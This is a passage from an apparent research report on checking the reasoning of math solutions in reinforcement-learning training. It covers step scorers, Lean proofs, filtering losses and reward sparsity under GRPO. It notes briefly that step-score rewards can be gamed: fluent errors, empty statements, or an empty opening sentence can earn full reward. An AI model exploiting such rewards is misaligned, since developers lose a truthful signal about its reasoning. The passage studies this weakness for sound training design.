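| Step scores | Fluent errors and empty statements | Correct steps that the scorer rates poorly |
| Lean | Proofs of a statement that does not match the question | Arguments that the model cannot write in Lean |

Based on the human labels from Mang and colleagues, a developer who kept only the correct answers whose reasoning Gemini accepted would reduce the share with flawed reasoning from 35% to about 2%, but would also discard 17% of the sound solutions.

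That loss would matter little if it fell evenly on all methods, because the developer could sample more solutions. It matters more if the check rejects sound solutions more often when they use an unusual method. Suppose a check accepts 90% of sound solutions that use a standard method but only 50% of those that use an unusual one. If the unusual method starts at 10% of sound solutions, its share falls to about 2% after three rounds, by the odds calculation for repeated filtering. A rubric that required the intended number theory could similarly make the prime search that Ren and colleagues classified as a shortcut rarer, even though the search proves its answer.

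The effect of a bad reasoning check also depends on whether it replaces the answer checker or supplements it. LogicGuide and CREST also require a right answer, so a rationale cannot pass on style alone. Tiwari and colleagues used only step scores, so an empty opening sentence could earn the full reward.

Requiring sound reasoning as well as a right answer makes rewards rarer on hard questions. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to a question have the right answer and half of those are sound. With eight solutions per group, the chance that none earns a reward is 17% if only the answer counts and 43% if the reasoning must be sound too. Such groups provide no training signal for GRPO, so a developer would need to draw more solutions per question and check the reasoning in more of them.
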